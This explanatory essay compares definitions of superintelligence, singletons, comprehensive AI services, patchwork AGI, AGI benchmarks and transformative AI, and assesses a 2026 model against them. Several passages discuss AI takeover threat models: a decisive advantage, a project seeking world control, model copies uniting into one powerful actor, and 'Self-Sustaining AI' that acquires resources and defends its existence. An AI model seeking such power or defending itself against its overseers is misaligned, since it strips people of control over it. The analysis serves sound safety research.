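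Whether a lead grows depends on the returns to AI research, as the growth equation from the previous section shows. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one three months behind the other, with capability again starting at 1 and growing at 50% a year. The table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's.

| | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
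| p = 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| p = 1 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| p = 1.5 | 1.27 | 1.56 | 12.25 |

The lead is three months throughout, but it becomes a large difference in capability only when p is above 1. The leader could also widen the gap by using its technology to hold others back, as Bostrom suggests. But the calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, followers can hire the leader's staff, study its products or steal its models, and they have time to catch up once the leader runs into physical limits.

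Even a large lead in capability may not bring power. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will give a "decisive economic and military advantage", and history offers some support. In the sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards with better weapons helped to bring down large American empires, although epidemics and many thousands of local allies also helped them. But the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a monopoly on one weapon is a much smaller advantage than superiority at nearly everything.

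Bostrom has a more general reason for expecting intelligence to bring power. *Superintelligence 8*, another of the reading group's guides, reports that he attributes humanity's dominance over other animals to a slightly expanded set of cognitive abilities. In his *Review of SuperIntelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes this and describes the system Bostrom expects as "almost omnipotent". Humans had roughly their present brains for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, which suggests that much of their power came from tools, knowledge and institutions that accumulated slowly. A superintelligence might build these far more quickly, but it would still need factories, materials and people's cooperation, at least at first.

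An agent's power also depends on what others can do. In Bostrom's book, an agent has a "superpower" in an area such as hacking or strategy only if its abilities in that area substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. At most one agent can therefore have a given superpower at any time. Drexler contrasts this with a "supercapability", an ability that is enormous by present standards. A system that could break into any of today's computer networks would have a supercapability, but it would have no superpower if equally advanced systems had already secured the networks. Drexler also expects that a project seeking world control, openly or secretly, would find it hard to avoid provoking pre-emptive opposition from powerful actors. Other states could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres while it was still vulnerable.

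The premise about acting as one is less demanding than it may sound. A singleton need not be a single mind, and Bostrom says it could contain a huge variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. It only has to behave "roughly like a coherent agent", according to the EA Forum's entry on the subject. A company with a chain of command might manage that, and so might thousands of copies of one system, since copying can give them the same goals. But if a project were about to gain decisive power, its executives, engineers, investors and government would have a great deal to fight over.

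If each premise has a 60% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole route has about a 13% chance. Yet Bostrom thinks life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. The two estimates are compatible because his hypothesis has no deadline and allows other routes. Societies have grown from bands to states to international organisations, and a catastrophic war could persuade people to integrate further. Civilisations might also converge on the same values, which Bostrom would count as a singleton too.

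### Superhuman services without a superhuman agent

Drexler's alternative is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which AI systems together become superhuman at practically everything, without any single system having to be superhuman at all of it. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. AI research also consists of tasks, including developing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. As specialised systems take over more of these tasks, AI progress speeds up and developers can produce new services more quickly. Eventually, developing new services becomes a service too. If someone needs a task done that no existing system can do, these development services build a system that can.

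This would be a kind of intelligence explosion in which the stock of technology improves, rather than one in which an agent rewrites itself. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said he wanted a new term because "when people say AGI they mean AGI agent". In his term, "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in AGI.

He also denies that many capable services would automatically add up to one agent. There is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents into one set, and services can have opposing jobs, with one proposing a design and another looking for its flaws. Treating them as one entity ignores the client's ability to consult either without the other.

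The most common reply is that competition will push services towards agency. A company whose software waits for a manager's approval after every step will lose business to one whose software runs the whole project. Drexler agrees that people will want systems that plan and act in the world. He distinguishes tactical decisions, where speed may justify handing over control, from strategic ones, where people have time to choose among excellent options prepared by AI. But tactical decisions can add up to a strategy. If a retailer's system sets prices, orders stock and negotiates with suppliers every hour, it may have settled most of the board's decisions before the board holds its quarterly meeting. Drexler treats the unintended emergence of agents as "a real concern", and he offers CAIS partly as a description of how people develop AI and partly as a recommendation for how to do it.

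Another reply is that the services may be more alike than they look. If the same model both proposes and criticises, its two copies may share blind spots, or even goals. A thousand competing companies could all rely on the same model. To address this, Drexler proposes using systems with different training, information and tasks, and keeping some of them as fixed functions that cannot negotiate with one another.

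How much copies of an AI would act as a single agent depends on what their goals refer to. If two copies negotiate against each other, each told to get the best price for its own client, their aims conflict even though their instructions are identical. If both instead have the goal of making a particular company prosper, they can cooperate without communicating.

### AGI as a network

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, makes a similar proposal about AGI. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which is an AGI. In the paper's example, a group of agents produces a financial report that no member could produce alone. An orchestrating agent receives the request, sends one agent to search for news and company filings, another to extract the figures, and a third to write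 code that analyses the trends, and then combines the results.

Their argument rests partly on the limits of single models. In late 2025, they noted that most models could not reliably complete software tasks of three hours or more. By November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, which weakens this part of the argument. The economic part has held up better. Using the most capable model for every task would be wasteful if cheaper specialists could do many of them well enough, and common standards make it easier for agents to find and hire one another.

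Tomašev and colleagues are less confident than Drexler that spreading ability across many systems will limit agency. They compare groups of AI agents to corporations, which can have aims that differ from those of their members. They also think it helps that many agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work against each other. But being copies would also make it easier for the group to become a single powerful actor.

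A network of agents might become an AGI without anybody noticing. Its skills could accumulate gradually, or a better orchestrator could suddenly get much more out of existing agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching whether groups routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general, and whether tightly connected clusters of agents persist. A network that includes people would still be a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the hypothesis and points out that checking each agent separately does not establish that the whole system is safe.

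### Close rivals and teams of agents in late 2026

By late 2026 several laboratories were releasing models of similar ability within weeks of one another. This is evidence that no developer had pulled far ahead, at least in public models. But the leading laboratories also had stronger unreleased models, which outsiders could not compare directly.

Even if the unreleased models were close in capability, the leader could still pull away later. In the table above, existing tests could hardly distinguish the leader's advantage after two years with p = 1 from its advantage with p = 1.5, but the gap goes on to widen only with p = 1.5.

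Developers and their customers were also using models as agents, singly and in large teams. People want AI that can plan and act, as Drexler's critics expected. This is consistent with CAIS, which includes agents as products for particular tasks. A team of several hundred copies is a service in Drexler's sense if it finishes its assignment and stops, but it is closer to a single actor if the copies share an aim that outlasts the assignment. Researchers would learn more about which it is by giving copies conflicting assignments and checking whether each one still served its own client than by counting the agents.

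### Three hard cases

A system that proves famous theorems but fails at routine office work isn't a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, because mathematics is only one domain. Erler and Müller note that Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence, citing Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go. It is sensible not to call the theorem-proving system a superintelligence, but that judgment depends on how one divides work into domains. Someone who lists algebra, geometry and number theory separately and treats all office work as one domain will rate the system much more highly.

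The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has the opposite worry, that no machine could qualify as superintelligent. In *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), he suggests that human emotional intelligence may result from how slowly people communicate compared with how fast they think. A machine without that limitation might be unable to reproduce it, and so could not beat us at everything. But Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions. A machine might also understand the effects of slow communication without communicating slowly itself, as a doctor can understand a disease she has never had.

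A market of a thousand specialist systems, each superhuman in its own field, is harder to classify. If a customer has to find the right specialists and combine their work over several weeks, the market resembles the scientific community, which Bostrom excluded from his definition of superintelligence. If a program can take any question, consult the right specialists and reply within seconds, the customer can hold a conversation with the market as a whole, and Bostrom's collective form seems to fit it. But the program may not change who owns the specialists or who can switch them off. If a thousand rival firms own them, the result could be a collective superintelligence in a world with no singleton.

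Finally, an adviser might be wiser than every human expert but take a month to answer any question. It would be too slow to count as quality superintelligence, which has to be at least as fast as a human mind. It would probably fail the general definition too, since an answer that takes a month is no use in a negotiation or a medical emergency. The same adviser, no wiser but running on chips 30,000 times as fast, would answer in about a minute and a half and might well qualify.

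The slow version could still matter more than many systems that qualify. Erler and Müller discuss proposals for an AI moral adviser that works out what its user's values imply and leaves the decision to the user. If a world government consulted such an adviser on every important question and always followed its advice, there would be a singleton, but it would be unclear whether the government or the adviser was its "single decision-making agency".

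## Artificial general intelligence: one name for several measures

Definitions of AGI differ in whom they compare the system with, which tasks or abilities they count, and how much help they allow it. The comparison group matters because AGI only has to be about as capable as people, whose abilities vary. A system could be better than the average adult at drafting a contract and much worse than the average lawyer. The choice of group hardly matters for superintelligence, which has to be far better than the best humans.

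### From a research aim to a finishing line

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, but hardly anyone noticed. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and that people could use in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same term for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud's paper. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, the group had already turned down "Real AI". Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion around 2005 that he had used the term first.

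Goertzel's book described AGI as AI with some self-understanding and autonomous self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. This description doesn't mention humans. Researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines rallied around the term at a time when anyone who talked about doing so seemed like "a nutcase", as Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He still calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Researchers could pursue AGI without specifying what would count as reaching it, but people needed to specify this once they began to forecast when AGI would arrive and to sign contracts that depended on it, as OpenAI and Microsoft did.

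### Performance across many tasks

Legg also helped to write the best-known definition based on performance, Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Position*). It rates a system by how well it performs and over how wide a range of tasks. An Emerging AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A Competent AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Expert AGI requires the 90th percentile and Exceptional AGI the 99th, while an artificial superintelligence outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues think the Competent level best matches what most people had meant by AGI. They require an AGI to be able to learn new skills, but not to have physical abilities.

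The comparison with *skilled* adults makes the levels more demanding than they sound. For translating Korean into Finnish, the comparison group is people who know both languages. A system could translate better than 99.9% of all adults and still fall short of the Competent level.

Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to count or what share of them qualifies as "most". They expect a very high share, though probably not 100%. Under a 90% rule, a system could fail 100 tasks on a list of 1,000 and still qualify, and those 100 could include every task that takes longer than a month. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise the framework for recognising only "narrow" and "general" systems. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse those tasks are.

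In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed measuring ten mental faculties instead of tasks. The faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. An evaluator would give the same unpublished tests of each faculty to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile rather than a single score. Burnell and colleagues set no threshold for AGI, but they expect that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will be unable to do some things that most people can do.

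The two proposals compare AI systems with different groups of people. A system that matches the median school-leaver in every faculty might still be a poor accountant, because accountants have spent years learning things the median school-leaver never studied.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to occupations, working hours or wages. Suppose physical work takes up 70% of an economy's working hours and earns 40% of its wages. A system that outperformed every desk worker but couldn't lift a box would cover 60% of the work by wages but only 30% by hours. Morris and colleagues infer from the closure of OpenAI's robotics division in 2021 that OpenAI probably doesn't mean to include physical work.

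The charter doesn't mention cost either. A system that writes better contracts than any lawyer but costs ten times as much would outperform lawyers without replacing them.

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition also contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. For example, looking after a man is paid work when a hired carer does it, but not when his daughter does. A change in the labour market could therefore make a system an AGI, or stop it being one, even if the system stayed the same.

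### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of statistical analysis of ability tests. The tests cover ten broad abilities suggested by the theory, each worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

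| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
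| Total | 27% | 57% |

Long-term memory storage means keeping what one has recently learned, such as the name of somebody one met yesterday. Both models scored zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. If storage counted for 30% and the other abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score about 44%. They also say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, not just any college graduate. They exclude physical skills, and they keep their definition separate from economic ones because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions.

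"A Definition of AGI" describes two workarounds that hide a weakness: using a search engine to make up for unreliable recall, and using a very long prompt in place of lasting memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, provided that the human participants get the same ones, though they concede that a search engine would spoil a test of memory. A system that relies on its tools could therefore pass only under the second approach.

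### Learning new skills, and generality alone

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence lies in learning new skills efficiently, not in having many skills. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests based on this idea, defines AGI as the ability to learn every skill that people can learn, and to learn it just as efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces the foundation's latest test, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

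Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. Together they solved every game, though some participants did not solve them all. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Leaving out those who gave up probably makes people look more efficient than they are and the baseline harder for an AI to beat.

Efficiency also depends on what one counts. ARC Prize counts actions in the game. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have, not the whole internet. A model that masters a game in thirty moves after training on billions of documents is efficient by ARC Prize's measure but extremely inefficient by Bach's. The cost of human play also depends on what one counts. ARC Prize paid participants about $13 per game, but electricity equal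 to the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

The least demanding definition requires only generality. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time were already AGIs, because they could discuss a wide range of topics and do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas regards the level of intelligence as a separate dimension. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is narrow despite its superhuman ability.

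A definition of AGI based on generality needs a minimum standard of performance. Without one, a program that answered every question at random would be perfectly general. Morris and colleagues make a milder version of this point, saying that a model that does mathematics but isn't reliably correct is not yet good enough for its generality to count.

### Averages and minimums

Anyone who measures several abilities has to decide how to combine the scores. The average and the minimum can rank the same systems in opposite orders, as in this invented example, where a score of 100 means fully human-level.

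| | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 100 | 65 |
| Mathematics | 100 | 60 |
| Reasoning | 95 | 60 |
| Vision | 85 | 65 |
| Long-term memory | 10 | 60 |
| Average | 78 | 62 |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 |

If the pass mark is 70, the uneven system qualifies as an AGI when judged by its average score but falls far short when judged by its minimum. A rule that requires 70 on most abilities, similar to the Levels of AGI, would also pass it, because it scores at least 70 on four of the five.

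With an average, excellent mathematics can make up for poor memory. This is reasonable if people use the system for separate tasks, such as translating a letter, which doesn't require remembering last month, and avoid using it for tasks it does badly. The minimum, which counts every ability as essential, is more realistic for a job such as managing a client's affairs for a year, because forgetting the client's instructions would undo much of the good work.

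Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places both rules in one family of means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent m,

M = ((s₁^m + s₂^m + … + sₙ^m)/n)^(1/m)

With m = 1 this is the ordinary average. As m falls, low scores pull the result down more, and as m goes to minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. At m = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. The geometric mean is 60 for the uneven system and 62 for the even one, so the ranking has already reversed.

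Fourati averages M over values of m from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score to 24%, from 58% in the earlier version of the results that Fourati used. GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage, and a single zero would make M zero for every m at or below 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a very small number, so the 24% depends partly on the choice of that number.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Their average has one advantage over the average in the invented example, because they set the mark for AGI at 100%. No ability can score more than its maximum, so the average reaches 100% only when every ability does. The average can therefore mislead people about how close a system is to AGI, but not about whether it has reached it.

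### Which definitions assume agency

OpenAI's charter assumes agency, because a system that waited for instructions at every step would not be "highly autonomous". ARC Prize's definition also implies agency, as Tom's did, because running a business is one of the skills people can acquire. The ARC-AGI-3 test requires much less agency, because its goals last only as long as a game.

Morris and colleagues deliberately rate autonomy on its own scale, which runs from a tool, through a consultant that acts only when asked, to a fully autonomous agent. People could use even an Exceptional AGI as a consultant. Burnell and colleagues would test planning, but a system could pass by drawing up plans on request for people to carry out. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning one point in a hundred. They list "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence,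 as a separate development that could come before or after AGI. Generality alone doesn't require agency either, since a model that only answers questions could be general.

None of these definitions assumes speed or unipolarity, any more than Mara's or Tom's did.

### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI "has arrived". But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was close or "sort of" here. According to Huxiu, Altman said a week before the launch that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said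 the company was 80% of the way, a figure that is hard to interpret without a definition of AGI.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which is linked to a conference and a journal on the subject, assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition or a test. It lists OpenAI's reported results: 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam; 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

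The comparison also treats Astra separately from OpenAI's other models. Within days of the AGI statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model, not Astra, produced the proof. OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which Brockman had pointed to, depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model that manages its tools and memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. With the adapter,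 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

Many people compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a huge improvement, especially since R&D World reports that some earlier leading models had scored 0.50% or less. TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If clearing the games made Astra an AGI, Opus 5 with that harness would be one too.

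With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, so it called this a material milestone, but it declined to call Astra an AGI. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", because the games are small, have fixed rules and are much simpler than the real world.

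### The verdicts

If generality is the only criterion, Astra is an AGI, but so were the models of 2023. This definition therefore gives no reason to announce an AGI era in September 2026 rather than in 2023.

Under the Levels of AGI, Astra is at least an Emerging AGI and may be a Competent one. The published scores don't settle which, because most are percentages of tasks completed, not percentiles of skilled people. A score of 41.4% on AutomationBench would be excellent if the median professional managed 30%, but poor if the median were 80%. Burnell and colleagues' framework can't be used to judge Astra without a full profile of its abilities, and in March they found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

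By the standard of OpenAI's own charter, Astra is probably not an AGI. TNW reports that in independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did better than its predecessor on long pieces of knowledge work but worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic importance. Its reliability also matters, since few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. According to Huxiu, Astra has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 12 hours on its own, but for an 80% chance the task can be only 70 minutes long. Huxiu also describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months, though older models must have made most of those decisions because Astra had been out for only a week.

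The psychometric definition almost certainly excludes Astra as well. The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for Astra. Astra invented a compact notation for tracking the ARC-AGI-3 games, but Huxiu observes that it could not accumulate such notations from one task to the next. If Astra scored zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 did, its total could not exceed 90% even with full marks for everything else.

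ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, and Astra, which scored 62.7% that way, has not done so. The 99.9% score shows that Astra can learn these games with its adapter, but ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill that a person can acquire.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found a similar split using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on performance supported the claim that AI systems were already AGIs because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

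Critics of the September announcements also used different rules. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is very likely right, but such a failure would count against Astra mainly under a minimum rule, because a system can fail a few simple tasks and still do most tasks better than most skilled adults. Goertzel objected that Astra only did faster what he could have done himself. But a Competent AGI only has to match the median skilled adult, and Goertzel is well above the median at AI research, so his objection is weak evidence against Astra being one.

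Developers released stronger models between September and early December 2026, but these don't change the verdicts much. The models of 2023 had already met the test of generality, and no model can improve noticeably on 99.9%. A newer model might well have reached the Competent level or satisfied OpenAI's charter, but nobody could show this without agreeing on a list of tasks and measuring how well skilled people do them. The psychometric verdict would be easier to change, because a model that could remember in March what a coworker had taught it in January would close the largest gap that Hendrycks and colleagues found.

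## Transformative AI: defined by its effect on society

Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by how much it changes society, so its definition doesn't have to specify which tasks a system must do or how well, as a definition of AGI does. Whether a system counts as TAI therefore depends partly on factors outside the system, such as how quickly businesses adopt it and whether governments let them.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

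In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that "precipitates a transition" at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose these revolutions after asking which developments in history were the most significant and whether AI could match them. He introduced the definition at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority.

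Defining TAI by its effect on society let Karnofsky avoid saying what the AI would be like. A funder who wants to know how many people AI will affect, and how deeply, can put aside whether it is conscious or has every human ability. Karnofsky also wanted to include systems that transform society through only a few superhuman abilities. His estimate of at least a 10% chance of TAI within 20 years depended on there being many routes to it, some of which don't require copying most of what a human brain does.

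Since this definition leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI is transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
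- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Only the condition about jobs describes an ability without mentioning a historical transition. If every government banned AI that could do most of 2016's jobs, that AI would satisfy the detailed definition but not the original one. Karnofsky thought such cases unlikely, though he acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other.

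The definition should also specify which year's jobs it counts. Most American workers farmed in 1800, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines took over most of the work of 1800, but people moved into other jobs. If people kept changing jobs in this way and the definition counted their current work, AI could take over one task after another without ever being able to do most of that work.

### Rival definitions and three levels

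*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares Karnofsky's original definition of transformative AI with three others. Allan Dafoe defines it as advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe define it as advanced systems whose long-term effects may be as profound as those of the industrial revolution. Michael Horowitz defines it as AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence.

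Horowitz's definition depends on what a system can do rather than its effect on society. It would include the chatbots of 2023 even if they had changed very little, and exclude a superintelligence that restructured the world economy. A change in power is enough to meet Dafoe's definition, so a surveillance system that made a dictatorship impossible to overthrow would count even if the economy did not change.

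Gruetzemacher and colleagues used another definition of transformative AI for their 2018 survey of AI researchers: AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. They didn't use the term in the questionnaire, but asked when AI systems could feasibly do a given share of the tasks people are paid for, at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AI being able to do half of these tasks in 10 years, 90% of them in 25 years and 99% of them in 50 years. These are forecasts of what AI could do, while the definition also requires it to replace people, and a shop with software capable of half its work might still keep all its staff.

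Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose three levels of TAI. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even if it had the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how extreme the change is and how much of society it affects.

| Level | Potential effect | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change mainly in one area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
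| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same, with radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Irreversibility alone is an easy criterion to meet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, which has lasted well over a century although other layouts are probably better, and few people would call it transformative.

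Karnofsky's TAI belongs at the top level, but the middle level is the one called "transformative AI", so the two are easy to confuse. For example, Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, quotes the middle-level definition but uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions as its benchmarks. It then defines TAI as AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society, a standard that electricity arguably meets.

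Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered Open Philanthropy's definition of the term misunderstood it. This may be because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase people usually use for a much smaller change than the definition describes. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being, and the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than those after the Black Death and the two world wars.

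### What the definition assumes

Suppose that over the next eighty years, a thousand rival companies sell software that reads scientific papers, suggests hypotheses and designs experiments whenever a scientist asks. It can't drive a car, negotiate a contract or tell a joke. If the resulting medicines, materials and energy sources change life as much as the industrial revolution did, the software is TAI by Karnofsky's original definition. It meets the definition even though it has no goals of its own and little generality, no single system or company dominates, and there has been no rapid takeoff.

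The definition assumes that people use AI, or at least that AI acts on the world. If two worlds developed identical software in 2030, but regulators in one of them kept it out of hospitals, factories and laboratories while all three reorganised around it in the other, only the second world would have TAI. Testing the software could not distinguish the two worlds. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone avoid this problem by requiring only the potential for such change, but then somebody has to judge what would have happened if people had used the software.

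Applying this definition also requires judging how much of the change to attribute to AI. Economic historians disagree about how much the steam engine contributed to the industrial revolution, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has brought about change on that scale by itself. If AI, cheap solar power and new biology together transformed the economy, people could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether AI had precipitated it.

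### Tenfold growth

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to make the historical comparison more exact in a 2020 report. Growth in world output rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. By analogy, she treated TAI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming that people use it wherever it is profitable. Growth is now 2–3% a year, so TAI would raise it to 20–30%.

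If output grows at a rate g each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years:

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after 25 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1.03 |
| 1% | 70 years | 1.28 |
| 3% | 23.4 years | 2.09 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 95 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 |

An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it doubles in less than three years and is about 700 times as large after 25.

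A growth rate is easier to check than "a transition comparable to the industrial revolution", but it excludes some changes that the original definition includes. The eighty-year transformation by scientific software, for example, might never push growth above 4%. Cotra's definition therefore requires very fast economic change, which Karnofsky's does not. Even so, Cotra's doesn't require a fast takeoff, since AI could improve for decades before growth reached 30%.

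Under Cotra's assumption about profitable use, a system could be TAI even if regulations kept it out of the economy. That seems right for a definition meant to capture what AI makes possible, but it has the awkward consequence that measured growth of 3% wouldn't rule out that TAI had arrived.

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, her report forecasts when a project might be able to obtain enough computing power to train a "transformative model", many copies of which would together have the required impact. This would come before growth could rise, because developers would still have to train the model successfully and people would have to put the copies to work.

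### Recognising the event, and recognising it in time

The industrial revolution had no single date either. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Open Philanthropy suggests that the revolution's eventual impact may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although much of it came later, and world growth picked up around 1850. An observer in 1810 could not have confirmed that a transformation of this size was under way, even by inspecting every steam engine in Britain.

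Forecasts of TAI have the same ambiguity. Someone who predicts it by 2036 could mean that developers will have built the system, that its effects will have become inevitable, or that society will have changed. Open Philanthropy meant the second, so even in 2036 people might not be able to tell whether its forecast was correct.

For people who want to prevent a catastrophe, the delay is a more serious problem than the ambiguity. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the event that matters to them is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of more capable AI, but they could come years apart, in either order.

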